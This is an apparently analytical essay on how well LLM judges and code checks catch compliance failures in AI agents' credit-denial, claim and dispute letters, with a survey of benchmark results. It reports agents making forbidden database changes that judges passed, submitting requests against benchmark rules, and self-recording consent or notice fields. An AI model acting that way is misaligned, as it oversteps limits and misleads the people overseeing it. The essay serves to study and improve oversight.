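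GPT-5.4, which became the benchmark's judge, had 5.6 percent false positives and 7.0 percent false negatives. These figures fit the reported kappa only if they are shares of all 341 items. The rate that matters for compliance is the share of items the attorneys failed that the judge passed, which must be higher than 5.6 percent. For example, if the attorneys failed 40 percent of all items, the judge passed 5.6 ÷ 40, or 14 percent, of those.

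Nagl also reviews a study by Cope and colleagues of 205 student scripts from four American law-school finals. GPT-5's grades correlated with the professor's at 0.78 to 0.93 when it was given the professor's rubric, and at 0.66 to 0.80 with a bare prompt. Across the studies in the review, a rubric written for the specific task improved agreement more than anything else. That favors writing a rubric item for each provision over asking a single question about Regulation B.

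None of these experiments used adverse action notices or claim denials. For finance, *Benchmarks Are Not Validation* (2026) recommends treating a judge's scores as diagnostic evidence and calibrating the judge against human-rated examples when the stakes are high. It also advises sending cases of strong disagreement to an expert instead of averaging the scores. The credit-scoring system was such a case, with scores of 1, 5 and 5, and the median of 5 hides the disagreement.

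### Two judges can agree and both be wrong

Srinivasan's two Claude judges agreed closely on compliance, but two judges can share the same errors. In AIReg-Bench, for example, GPT-4o and Grok 3 mini had a kappa of 0.92 with each other, higher than any model's kappa with the human median. Their kappas with that median were 0.775 and 0.730. Both models scored 42.5 percent of the excerpts too high, and much of their agreement must have come from being lenient on the same excerpts.

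Judge models can also agree with one another because they take the same side in a dispute between human experts. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) compared 26 models with three examiners on 15 Thai bar-exam essays. On ten essays, where the grading rules were explicit, the models and examiners largely agreed. On the other five, the rules didn't cover a correct answer that left out a decisive statutory citation. Two examiners gave these answers 6 to 8 points, and the third gave 1 or 2. Twenty-two models scored in or near the majority's range, and none consistently scored in the third examiner's range. Agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.77 among three leading models and 0.36 among the examiners.

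Claim denials also often raise the question of how to treat a missing citation. Where a state requires the insurer to cite the policy provision, the dissenting examiner's approach is right, and a panel of models would probably have outvoted that examiner. The rubric should specify how to score a missing citation before any judge reads a letter.

### What a score of 81.5 percent can hide

False passes and false fails affect a compliance score differently, so the judge needs a separate error rate for each. Suppose 700 of a bank's 1,000 denial letters comply with Regulation B, and the judge passes 95 percent of those and 50 percent of the other 300.

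| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 665 | 35 | 700 |
| Non-compliant | 150 | 150 | 300 |
| Total | 815 | 185 | 1,000 |

The bank would report a compliance rate of 81.5 percent when the true rate is 70 percent. A manager who assumed that all 815 letters that passed were lawful would be wrong about 150 of them, or about 18 percent.

The same judge would report 50 percent if no letter complied and 95 percent if every letter did. This 45-point range shrinks the differences between agents. If one agent's letters complied 20 percentage points more often than another's, their scores would differ by only nine points. The judge overstates compliance when the true rate is below about 91 percent and understates it above that.

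A second judge helps only if it makes different mistakes. If both judges had these error rates, their errors were independent, and a letter had to pass both, the 150 false passes would fall to about 75. All 150 would remain if the second judge made exactly the same mistakes as the first, because the two would agree on every letter.

### Correcting the score

A company that knows both rates can work backward from the reported score:

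True compliance rate = (reported pass rate − pass rate on non-compliant letters) ÷ (pass rate on compliant letters − pass rate on non-compliant letters)

In the example, that is (0.815 − 0.50) ÷ (0.95 − 0.50), or 0.70. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 for imperfect screening tests, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it again for judge models. With the same two rates, a score of 0.80, like those in LongHorizon-Bench, would become 0.67, but the actual rates for that benchmark's judge are unknown.

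Measuring these rates requires letters that a qualified person has labelled. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) provides a margin of error that reflects both the number of letters the judge scored and the number people labelled. Suppose lawyers label 100 letters as compliant and 100 as non-compliant, and find the rates in the example. If the judge scored 1,000 letters, the corrected estimate of 70 percent has a 95 percent margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way.

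With a judge that passes half of all violations, reducing the margin to five points would take about 700 labelled letters, even if the judge scored an unlimited number. Lawyers could get the same precision without the judge by reading about 320 letters chosen at random, so using this judge would more than double their reading. If it passed only 5 percent of violations, about 105 labelled letters would be enough, about a third of the number needed without a judge.

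Lee and colleagues give an example in which about 200 labels produce an interval less than ten points wide. But the corrected rate in that example is zero, and the method cuts off the part of the interval below zero, which makes it narrower. A bank with a middling compliance rate would probably need more labels or a better judge to get an interval that narrow.

The labelled sample must contain enough violations. If 95 percent of a bank's letters comply, a random sample of 200 will include only about ten that don't. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) tested whether recommended items existed in a catalog. One dataset had only three labelled negatives, and three of its four corrected rates came out below zero. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about ten letters of each kind first, then using the early error rates to decide how to divide the rest.

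A bank could collect violations from past examinations or create them by introducing faults into compliant letters. The ECOA notice is easy to delete, but its absence is also easy for the judge to catch. A false-pass rate measured on such letters would understate how often the judge passes letters that give vague reasons, so the bank should measure the rate separately for each provision. Items that code can check don't need a judge. The lawyers should also label the letters without seeing the judge's verdicts. The catalog study's labelling form showed the verdicts, and the study acknowledges that this pulls labels toward the judge's answer.

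The rates can also go out of date. Nagl cites a study in which model updates changed a judge's severity by up to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale, so a bank has to repeat the measurement whenever the judge changes. A new agent may also require new labels. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), reusing the rates for another model's outputs assumes the judge scores both models' outputs in the same way. That assumption would be false for a judge that gives its own writing higher scores.

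Some judge models miss so much that their scores are hardly worth correcting. *Catching One in Five* (2026) found that a judge monitoring transaction agents in live use caught only about a fifth of the known kinds of defect. If such a judge finds no defects, the true defect rate is still almost entirely unknown.

Even with a perfect correction to the total, the bank would know only that about 300 of its 1,000 letters break the rule, not which ones. Half of them are among the 185 letters that the judge model failed, where a reviewer can find them quickly. The other 150 are among the 815 that passed, and a lawyer who read 100 of those at random would find about 18 violations.

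## CXBench: dividing the checks between code and a judge model

A company can reduce false passes by giving its judge model fewer questions to answer. A confident tone has no effect on a program that compares two dates, and the program gives the same answer every time. *CXBENCH* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides compliance checks between code and a judge model. The benchmark has 120 customer-service tasks, 20 each in banking, insurance, healthcare, telecommunications, utilities and government benefits. In each task, an AI agent talks to a customer played by another language model, looks up records and prepares a request such as a payment dispute. The system saves every message and action in order, which gives the graders much more evidence than a finished letter would.

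Each run gets two verdicts. The outcome verdict depends on whether the final business record is right, and the process verdict on whether the agent did everything it had to do along the way.

### From Regulation E to a verdict

Yu and colleagues extracted 55 obligations from regulatory sources and merged duplicates to get 53 rule cards. Each card pairs a cited legal requirement with the evidence graders should expect to find in the conversation.

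One banking card comes from Regulation E, the federal rule on electronic transfers. Under the CFPB's *§ 1005.11 Procedures for resolving errors*, a bank may ask a customer who reports an error orally to confirm it in writing within 10 business days. If it does, it must tell her so when she reports the error and give her the address for the confirmation. The notice matters because the bank doesn't have to credit her account while it investigates if it doesn't receive the confirmation in time.

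In the task, a cash machine gave the customer $60, but her account shows a $100 withdrawal. She reports this orally, and her bank requires written confirmation.

| Part of the card | Content |
|---|---|
| Source | 12 CFR 1005.11(b)(2) |
| When it applies | The customer reports the error orally and the bank requires written confirmation |
| What the agent must do | Tell her about the requirement and where to send the confirmation |
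| Evidence | A message in the conversation that contains both facts |
| Test | The message comes before the agent asks her to approve the draft dispute |

Suppose two agents file the same correct dispute over the missing $40, but only the first gives her the notice. Both pass on outcome, but the second fails on process. The agent can use any wording that conveys the two facts.

The test differs slightly from Regulation E, which requires the notice "when the consumer gives the oral notification". A program needs a definite event to check for, so Yu and colleagues used the request for approval as the checkpoint. An agent that gave the address one message later would fail, although a lawyer might well accept the notice because the customer heard it during the same call. Yu and colleagues describe the checkpoint as the benchmark's own choice, not a legal deadline.

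### What code checks and what the judge reads

Code checks the order of events, the agent's permissions, and whether the request that went through matches the one the customer approved. The judge model assesses the meaning of messages, including whether a message contained the required information and whether the agent promised a result it couldn't guarantee or threatened an unlawful disconnection. For each item on its checklist, the judge gives a verdict, cites the event it relied on and rates the severity. Any failed item, however minor, fails the run, and a run passes on process only if both the code and the judge pass it.

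Seven models attempted every task, for a total of 840 runs. The agents got the outcome right in 582 runs, or 69.3 percent, but passed both checks in only 116, or 13.8 percent. Yu and colleagues call the other 466 "false-passes" because a check of the outcome alone would have accepted them. The gap was widest in banking, where agents got 94.3 percent of outcomes right but passed both checks in only 5.7 percent of runs. Models with the same outcome score also differed in their process scores. GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash each got 77.5 percent of outcomes right, but GLM-5.1 passed both checks in 21.7 percent of runs and DeepSeek-V4-Flash in 13.3 percent.

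Of the 466 runs with a correct outcome and a faulty process, the judge alone rejected 329, code alone rejected 38, and both rejected 99. If code had been the only process check, most of these runs would have passed.

Some of these failures break a company's rules but not the law. In 47 of the 466 runs, the agent didn't follow a rule to read a summary of the insurance policy before checking whether the caller may report the claim. The company's workflow sets that order, but the cited regulations don't require it. In one such case, the agent prepared a correct request to review a vehicle as a total loss, and the customer approved it. The code check failed the run because the agent never checked the caller's authority. The judge model failed it partly because the agent had given the required notices with a first draft and hadn't clearly carried them over to the corrected one. An insurer might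 want both steps, but a regulator might not object if they were missing.

Yu and colleagues compared the judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with one software engineer who labelled 120 runs by a single agent. The two agreed on 106, or 88.3 percent. The judge passed 10 of the 93 runs that the engineer failed, a false-pass rate of about 11 percent. Because so few runs passed, those 10 made up almost a third of the judge's 33 passes. No lawyer labelled any of the runs. The team had also used them to refine the judge, so it may do worse on new ones.

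### Forbidden actions that judge models passed

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) reports a kind of violation that judge models usually missed and a very simple program always caught. This is a reason not to leave most of the work to the judge, even though CXBench might suggest doing so. The study used tau2-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve customers of an airline and a shop under a written policy. In one episode, a customer asks the agent to cancel a reservation that the policy doesn't allow it to cancel. The agent cancels it anyway, and the conversation ends pleasantly.

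Im scored 2,160 episodes in several ways. The benchmark's built-in scoring compares the final database and the agent's required actions with a reference answer. A judge model scores the conversation, with or without the policy. The third method, a "boundary evaluator", checks only whether, at the moment of action, the agent changed the database in a task that called for a change. The judge gave the same verdict twice on 98.2 percent of episodes, but it agreed with the built-in scoring on only 56.2 percent. It passed 929 of the 1,007 episodes that the built-in scoring failed.

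To find out which method was right, Im and a colleague labelled 120 episodes without seeing the automatic verdicts. They judged whether the agent had handled the task correctly, followed the policy, and made the right decision about changing the database. Before they settled their differences, they agreed on 84 percent of episodes for the task, 75 percent for the database decision, and 65 percent for the policy. Agreement on the policy rose to 74 percent after a meeting to clarify that criterion.

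The table compares the methods with the final labels. The percentages are weighted to represent all 2,160 episodes, and the judges read full conversations.

| Method | Task | Policy | Decision to act | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) | Fully correct episodes failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in scoring | 82% | 65% | 76% | 0 | 9 |
| Check at the moment of action | 77% | 60% | 71% | 0 | 2 |
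| GPT-4.1-mini as judge | 60% | 68% | 58% | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol as judge | 74% | 60% | 67% | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy | 58% | 46% | 56% | 0 | 40 |

The weaker judge passed nearly every forbidden change, and giving it the policy didn't help. Once the stronger judge had the policy, it caught all 11 forbidden changes but also failed 40 of the 55 episodes in which the agent had done everything right. A bank that gives its judge the text of Regulation B, as the AIReg-Bench results support, should therefore also test the judge on lawful letters.

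On policy compliance, no method beat the 69 percent that a rule would score by always answering "compliant." The two people also had trouble agreeing on this question, so the column is weak evidence of which method is best.

The check at the moment of action caught only 24 of the 53 episodes in which people thought the agent had made the wrong decision about the database. In 25 of the 29 it missed, the task called for a change and the agent made one, but with the wrong content or at the wrong time. The built-in scoring caught 40 of the 53, but it needs a complete reference answer for every task, which a company doesn't have for live customers.

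The comparison is also unfair to the judges because the simple check was given advance information about whether each task called for a change, which is most of the answer in the cancellation case. For a loan, the equivalent would be knowing in advance whether the bank should approve it. But lenders can use the same idea where the expected action is certain. When an application's status changes to "denied", a notice should normally follow, so a program can list every denial without one.

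Im also tested safeguards in which a model reviewed each change before the agent made it, but they didn't significantly reduce forbidden changes. In one episode, the reviewing model rejected a legitimate change to an order five times, mostly because it couldn't confirm that the order was still pending. The software had given it only the first 800 characters of each message, and the order's status began at character 950. LongHorizon-Bench's second judge had a similar problem with its 220-character previews.

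### Whether a model can sort the requirements itself

A quick way to decide which requirements go to code and which to a judge model is to ask a language model. In *Not Self-Decidable*, Rhodes (2026) tested this on 832 separate conditions from six collections, including the EU AI Act, guidance from the brokerage regulator FINRA, and the rules of a credit agent in actual use. Four models labelled whether each condition could be settled by a fixed procedure or needed judgment.

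Many rules need both kinds of check. Rhodes gives the example of a firm that must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. Code can compare the dates, but deciding whether a conflict is material takes judgment. If the firm leaves that decision to code, the program may approve any disclosure that mentions a conflict. If it sends the dates to a judge model, it wastes a model call. The first mistake is worse because a wrong approval looks like any other pass.

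The models agreed almost perfectly on obvious cases, with kappas from 0.92 to 0.99. On the regulatory text, kappas fell to between 0.20 and 0.50, and the models erred in opposite directions. Llama-3.1-70B labelled 37 percent of the conditions that required judgment as suitable for code, while GPT-4o assigned a judge to 74 percent of the conditions suitable for code.

On the credit agent's 73 conditions, all four models tended to err in the dangerous direction, labelling between 29 and 71 percent of the judgment conditions as suitable for code. GPT-4o, the most cautious model on regulatory text, made this error most often. Even when all four models chose code, they were right only 83 percent of the time on the credit agent's rules, compared with 97 percent on regulatory text.

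One of those rules forbids the agent to set a field called "customer_consent_logged" to true without explicit consent. A program can easily look up the field, but because the agent fills it in, the value shows only what the agent claimed. Rhodes proposes writing the check first and accepting it only if it reads fields the agent can't write and passes several tests. This raised the share of correct choices only to 85 percent, and it replaced 27 percent of judge calls, compared with 56 percent for simple unanimity.

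Rhodes's title says that language models "cannot" draw this boundary, which is more than the evidence supports. The four models are dated, and the one reasoning model added later was small, though it did worse than the others on the credit rules. Another model supplied the reference labels for the regulatory text. A separate test used 53 FINRA rules labeled by a person. The models again disagreed with one another, with kappas from 0.34 to 0.48, and all erred toward caution, sending 45 to 85 percent of the rules suitable for code to a judge model.

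Dividing the checks between code and a judge model is manageable for a denial notice, regardless of what the models can do. Section 1002.9 has about ten requirements, and a lawyer and a programmer can sort them once. Rhodes, by contrast, is concerned with agents that encounter thousands of outside rules while they work.

### Assigning the checks on a denial notice

The table gives one way to divide the checks on the refused car loan.

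| Check | Who settles it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Lender's name and address | Code | The correct text is on record |
| Applicant's address | Code | It should match her last known address in the bank's files |
| Federal agency | A person once, then code | The right agency depends on the type of lender, not on the applicant |
| 30-day deadline | Code; a person if the completion date is unclear | The calculation is simple, but the starting date may not be |
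| ECOA notice | Code for an exact copy; a judge for other wording | The rule accepts "substantially similar" text |
| Specificity of reasons | A judge; a person for borderline cases | Many phrases can name the same factor |
| Misleading wording | A judge flags it; a person decides | It depends on what the whole letter leads her to believe |

To check the deadline, code should take the dates from the systems that receive documents and send mail. If the agent itself records "notice sent", the code has the same problem as with the consent field. A person also has to specify which documents complete an application.

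Code can help check whether a reason is specific enough, but it can't settle the question. A search for "internal standards" will find some bad reasons, but a search for "policy" would also reject lawful sentences that mention a policy and name the factor. A list of approved phrases would accept a reason copied from the official sample form even when the lender used a narrower reason.

The bank can move some of this work to code by having the agent select reasons from a coded list. For example, if the bank's system automatically rejects anyone with a bankruptcy, the CFPB commentary requires the notice to give that specific factor. A program can check this by comparing the selected reason with the recorded trigger. If the agent writes free prose instead, a judge model has to decide whether "past financial difficulties" means the bankruptcy and is specific enough.

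A person needs to check for misleading wording because a letter can give the true reason and still deceive. Suppose the notice correctly cites the woman's debts and adds, "Pay off one credit card and we will approve you next time," when the bank has made no such commitment. A judge model could flag the sentence, as CXBench's judge does with unsupported promises, but one as strict as GPT-5.6 Sol when given the policy would also flag many harmless letters. Someone should read the flagged letters before the bank rewrites them, and should also read a sample of the unflagged ones.

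Some duties arise in conversation, and a letter won't show whether the lender met them. When a lender refuses someone who applied by telephone, the commentary requires it to ask for her name and address so that it can send the written notice. If she declines to give them, it has no further duty to notify her. A judge model can read the transcript to see whether a voice agent asked, and if she answered, code can check that a letter followed. The lender also owes no notice if she expressly withdraws her application. An agent that records "I'll think about it" as a withdrawal would make a missing notice look lawful, so the judge model should check what she said.

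Insurers need the same care in choosing what the code checks in claim letters. *Evaluating Bounded Autonomy in Regulated Agentic AI* (Sarkar, 2026) used a rule that blocked any answer without a citation. In two small pilots of eight tasks each, the rule never blocked an answer, because the model cited a provision whenever it answered. An insurer's program should therefore check that the cited exclusion exists in the homeowner's policy, and the judge model should decide whether the letter explains how the exclusion applies.

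### Fixing one reading of the law

Turning a legal requirement into code means choosing an interpretation in advance. In *Code-Driven Law*, Hildebrandt (2020) questions whether people can foresee enough when they codify legal norms. Regulation B's commentary, for example, leaves open whose factors count when an underwriter approves an agent's draft after reading only a summary. A programmer would have to pick one answer, and the program would apply it to every letter, though a court might later choose the other.

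A judge model has the same problem because it also has to interpret the rule, and its interpretation is harder to see. That interpretation may also change with the rule's wording. When Rhodes reworded conditions without changing their meaning, Claude Opus reversed its own label on 33 percent of the contested ones and 5 percent of the clear ones. Those labels were about whether code could check a condition, not whether an agent had complied with it, but a compliance judge could have the same weakness.

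A rule card at least puts the interpretation next to its source, where a lawyer can find it. Anyone who reads the Regulation E card can see that the benchmark moved the deadline to the request for approval, and can object. Yu and colleagues make this point about their citations, but add that being open to inspection doesn't make an interpretation correct.

A company can also correct a card and score its saved records again. Yu and colleagues did something similar after a test in which GPT-5.4 submitted requests itself instead of leaving that step to the system. The benchmark had rules against direct submission, and the model's rate of passing both checks fell from 20.8 to 0.8 percent. When the researchers rescored the same records without those rules, the rate was 18.3 percent, and the remaining difference was not statistically significant.

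This reply holds only if someone competent inspects the cards. Software engineers reviewed the CXBench cards, which Yu and colleagues acknowledge was not independent legal validation. A mistaken card does more damage than an erratic judge model in one respect, because it produces the wrong result on every letter it covers. A lawyer should approve each card before use and review it when the rule changes. The company should also keep the old versions so that, if Illinois amends its complaint notice again, an insurer can identify the letters it scored under the old wording.

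## InsClaimBench: many correct items, few fully correct claims

Splitting a rule into separate items makes each item easier to check, but a lawful letter has to satisfy all of them, and small error rates on each item add up. *InsClaimBench* (Zhang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in insurance claims. It has 3,780 auto, property and health claims with 86,656 true-or-false rule judgments, about 23 per claim. The benchmark tests models that decide claims, not judge models that score letters, but errors compound the same way in both tasks.

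### From 23 rules to one payment

The benchmark draws on real claim materials and insurance rules. The rules are probably Chinese, since Zhang and colleagues work at Chinese universities and give amounts in yuan, though they don't name the country. GPT-5.6-Sol, one of the six models tested, wrote the synthetic claim files, which might have given it an advantage. When the researchers had a DeepSeek model write the files instead, no model's accuracy on payout decisions changed by more than 1.09 percentage points for any type of insurance.

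For each claim, a model judges the individual rules and then three modules: whether the policy and claim are eligible, whether a covered event caused the loss, and whether the coverage terms and exclusions allow payment. It then decides whether to pay and how much. Insurance experts wrote the logic that derives each module's reference answer from the rules.

In a worked example, a patient claims for treatment during the waiting period, an initial stretch of the policy when some claims aren't payable. The waiting period doesn't block a claim if the cause was an accident or the policy waives the period. This was an accident, so the claim goes ahead. The bill is 24,000 yuan, but 2,000 is outside the coverage and other compensation has already covered 10,000. That leaves 12,000 yuan. The policy pays half of the first 10,000 and all of the last 2,000, for a total of 7,000.

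A model that missed the accident exception would wrongly deny this claim. If it applied that exception but also found a waiver that didn't exist, it would still get the payment right, because either exception is enough.

### Most rules right, most claims partly wrong

The fourth column shows what share of claims would be fully correct if each had 23 rules and the model's errors were independent. For GPT-5.6-Sol, this is 0.9548^23, or about 35 percent.

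| Model | Rules right | All rules right | All right if errors were independent | Payout decision right | Decision and amount right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 95.48% | 36.90% | 35% | 80.05% | 69.72% |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 94.58% | 31.96% | 28% | 79.29% | 73.15% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 91.85% | 26.43% | 14% | 76.64% | 64.88% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 91.48% | 15.03% | 13% | 74.23% | 47.54% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 89.31% | 14.68% | 7% | 80.19% | 64.26% |
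| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 87.13% | 26.51% | 4% | 77.46% | 69.21% |

The estimate is close for GPT-5.6-Sol but far too low for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, whose errors must be concentrated in some claims. Differences in the number of rules per claim explain only part of the gap. Even if half the claims had 10 rules and half had 36, independent errors would leave only about 13 percent of DeepSeek's claims fully correct.

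Some rules were also much harder than others. DeepSeek got one property rule wrong in 76.56 percent of the claims where that rule applied, so at most 23.44 percent of those claims could be fully correct. GPT-5.6-Sol's most frequent error was misjudging whether an exclusion applied to an expense, which it did in 44 percent of the relevant property claims.

Four claims experts, working in two pairs, reviewed about a tenth of the benchmark without seeing the reference answers. The members of each pair judged the same claims independently and gave the same true-or-false answer about 91 percent of the time. Some of the models' apparent errors may therefore be on questions on which experts also disagree.

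### Right decisions for wrong reasons

Kimi-K2.6 made the most correct payout decisions but had the fewest fully correct claims. About 84 percent of its correct decisions came with at least one wrong rule judgment, compared with 60 percent for GPT-5.6-Sol.

An extra mistake that doesn't change the payment can still put the wrong reason in a denial letter. Suppose a homeowner's policy excludes the damage to her foundation because settling caused it, but the agent denies the claim because it wrongly believes she reported it late. A test of decision accuracy would count the denial as correct, even though the letter gives her the wrong ground to contest.

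*Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) reports a similar problem in simulated banking work. In one task, agents had to divide $40,000 among three partners. Every attempt paid out exactly $40,000, so a check of the total would have passed them all, but 15 of the 32 attempts gave one partner $165 too much and the other partners too little.

The opposite mistake also occurred in InsClaimBench. GPT-5.6-Sol reached the wrong payout decision in about one in seven of the claims where it had judged every rule correctly. An insurer can prevent this by having code combine the rule judgments, since the experts' logic determines the payout decision once every rule has been judged, but code would not correct a wrong rule judgment.

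### Seven items at 95 percent

The notice for the refused car loan had seven checks. If an agent satisfies each check in 95 percent of its letters and the errors are independent, about 70 percent of the letters (0.95^7) will satisfy all seven. For 95 percent of the letters to satisfy all seven, the agent would have to satisfy each check in about 99.3 percent of them.

The 70 percent estimate is near the low end of what is possible. A 5 percent error rate on seven items produces 35 faults across 100 letters. The number of faultless letters can range from 65, if every fault is in a different letter, to 95, if five letters contain all the faults. The average item score is 95 percent in both cases.

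Faults in real letters will often cluster. An agent that misreads the file may name the wrong reason and also make a misleading promise about what the applicant should fix. *FinFIRST* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) has 123 financial research questions with an average of 5.7 rubric items each. Claude Opus 5 satisfied 87.59 percent of the items. If its errors had been independent, about 47 percent of its answers would have been fully correct, but 69.11 percent were, which suggests that its errors clustered.

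A judge model's verdicts on one answer are also linked. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026), the answer's estimated overall quality accounted for 73 to 85 percent of the statistical dependence between pairs of verdicts. Some of this dependence is legitimate, because good answers satisfy more items. But a judge may also pass a weak item because the rest of the letter is good, which psychologists call a halo effect. To limit this, the main tests in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* had language models score one criterion at a time.

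The direction of a judge's errors matters as much as their number. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5, the main judge in LongHorizon-Bench, on short science answers with ten-item checklists. The judge was wrong on 4.72 percent of items, accepting 10.4 percent of those missing from the answers and rejecting 0.1 percent of those present.

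If errors are independent, a judge with those rates would pass about 99 percent of faultless seven-item letters and about 10 percent of letters missing one item. A judge that erred 5 percent of the time in each direction would pass only about 4 percent of the letters missing one item but would fail 30 percent of the faultless ones. Both judges are about 95 percent accurate per item. Zhu also found that five of the 130 checklist lines produced 25 of the 85 errors, so rewriting those five lines might remove many of the errors.

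### Averaging the items or requiring all of them

Harvey, which makes AI for lawyers, counts a task in its legal benchmark as complete only if the agent satisfies every criterion. Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra (2026), in *Open-Sourcing Harvey’s Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark*, argue that a report identifying eight of ten risks in a merger isn't 80 percent useful, because a missing risk could change the terms of the deal. In Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), which uses the benchmark's unpublished tasks, the leading model satisfied 96.30 percent of the criteria but completed only 27.08 percent of the tasks.

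Requiring every item also makes the score vulnerable to rubric mistakes. Harvey removed 17 criteria from the 120 unpublished tasks because no agent could satisfy them. If each was in a different task, 14 percent of the tasks had been impossible to pass. With about 60 criteria per task, as in the public set, averaging the criteria instead would have lowered the score on each of those tasks by less than two percentage points.

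The choice of measure can also change which agent looks better. In FinFIRST, Claude Opus 5 satisfied more items than GPT-5.6-Sol, but GPT-5.6-Sol had more fully correct answers. Bank-World gives an attempt zero if it fails a mandatory item and otherwise allows partial credit. On its single-turn tasks, Gemini 4 Argon had a higher average score than Claude Opus 5.5 (0.513 against 0.438) but fully completed fewer of its 200 attempts (77 against 84). Gemini's average was higher because 28 of its attempts earned partial credit, compared with four for Opus 5.5.

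A score for the legal minimum under Regulation B should require every applicable item, because a consumer denial notice breaks the rule if it omits any required part, goes out late, or gives a false reason. But the statement of reasons and the offer to supply them should count as a single item, since either is enough, as with the two exceptions in the waiting-period example.

The bank can average items that go beyond the law, such as whether the letter gives the exact ratio. *KWBench* (2026), a benchmark of professional work, combines the two approaches. A response scores zero if it fails any mandatory item; otherwise it scores 0.40, plus up to 0.60 for optional items. A bank that used this formula should still publish the mandatory pass rate separately, because an average of 0.70 wouldn't show how many letters were unlawful.

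Some items should count only if another passes. If an insurer's letter cites the wrong exclusion but clearly explains how it applies, simple averaging still gives credit for the explanation. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric scoring, calls this false credit and attributes it to counting each item independently. The rubric should score the explanation only after the judge has confirmed that the exclusion is correct.

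Item scores still help find the cause of failures. If 30 of 100 letters fail, the bank needs to know whether one missing template paragraph caused all 30 or the agent made 30 different mistakes.

### Changing one fact

InsClaimBench also tests whether models respond when the facts change. Each original claim has about nine variants with controlled changes to the facts, giving 3,405 pairs of an original and a variant. When a model had judged a module correctly and the new facts changed the correct answer, it got the new answer wrong 28.57 to 39.98 percent of the time. In some pairs, a module's correct answer changed but the correct payment didn't. Even when a model got both payments right in such a pair, it misjudged a changed module 27 to 68 percent of the time, though each of those percentages is based on only 111 to 147 pairs.

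The same method can show whether a judge model is checking a denial or only recognizing the form of a good letter. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that a valid judge must keep its verdict after an irrelevant edit and change it after a relevant one. A judge that passes everything meets the first condition, so testing only with irrelevant edits is not enough.

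Chen and colleagues tested whether seven judge models could tell when scientific claims went beyond their evidence. The judges kept their verdicts after 94.5 percent of irrelevant edits but changed them after only 31.9 percent of relevant ones. They were better at noticing when a claim had been broadened to cover more situations than when its wording had been strengthened. This weakness could matter for a letter in which "we may reconsider" becomes "we will approve you".

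In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) gave the judge two medical answers for each rubric item, one written to satisfy the item and one to violate it. The judge's verdict reversed as it should have in only 37.7 percent of 493 pairs. The judge was a small, older model, and some answers may not have satisfied or violated the item as intended, so stronger judges would probably do better.

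Judges did much better when they had source documents to check against. In *Eval-Pair Matrix*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) altered a fact in the documents that models used to answer questions, for example changing a 48 percent rise in basketball attendance to 35 percent. Judges with the original documents flagged 84.6 percent of the answers that followed the altered fact. They were about as likely to catch these errors in answers from their own model as in answers from other models, which suggests that self-preference is less of a problem when the judge has evidence to check.

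An evaluator could start with a denial letter that passes and change one thing at a time, in either the letter or the evidence behind it.

| Change | Correct response from a judge with the file | Can a judge with only the letter respond correctly? |
|---|---|---|
| The opening sentence becomes more polite | Same verdict | Yes |
| "Excessive obligations in relation to income" becomes "You did not meet our internal standards" | Fail on specificity | Yes |
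| The decision record now gives short residence as the only reason, but the letter still cites debts | Fail on accuracy | No |
| The plumber's report now describes a burst pipe, but the letter still describes a slow leak | Fail on the explanation of the denial | No |

A judge that has the file but still passes the letters in the last two rows is either missing the change or not using the file.

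## Adverse action reasons: whether the stated reasons are the real ones

A judge that has the file can compare a denial letter with the recorded decision, but Regulation B also requires the stated reasons to be the real ones. When a complex model makes the decision, the lender may not know the real reasons.

The CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights* (January 2025) describes auto lenders whose credit scoring models in some cases used more than a thousand variables. The lenders had processes for turning a bad score into a short list of reasons, but had not validated that those processes produced accurate results. Federal examiners directed them to test and validate the methods they used to identify principal reasons. The lenders revised their policies and submitted reports on their validation work, which the examiners were still reviewing when the report was published.

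The CFPB names no lenders and doesn't report how many notices, if any, gave a false reason. It also doesn't prescribe a test. Its report cites the two circulars on AI that the CFPB later withdrew, but the standard the agency applied comes from the official comments.

### Two identical letters

Suppose two banks, Alder and Birch, both reject the woman's car loan application, and each sends her a notice giving the reason "Excessive obligations in relation to income". Her debt-to-income ratio is 52.3 percent. Alder uses a program that rejects everyone whose ratio is above 45 percent. Birch uses a scoring model, and separate software selects the debt reason whenever the ratio is above 45 percent, regardless of what lowered the score. Birch's model would still reject her if her ratio were 35 percent, but it would approve her if the only change were that she had lived at her current address for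 five years instead of eight months.

Alder's letter is accurate and Birch's is not, but they match word for word, so a judge model that reads only the letters must give them the same verdict. It will either wrongly pass Birch's letter or wrongly fail Alder's. A more capable judge or a longer rubric would not prevent this error.

Adding the agent's memo to the judge's input helps only if the memo is better evidence of the real reason than the letter is. If the same software supplied the reason for both, any mistake in it will appear in both. To catch it, someone has to examine how the bank reached the decision.

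*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* quotes a 1976 Senate report on why Congress required reasons. The report argued that creditors who must explain their decisions are less likely to discriminate. That deterrent fails if a lender can refuse someone for a forbidden reason and write down an innocuous one.

### Ranking reasons by their share of the score gap

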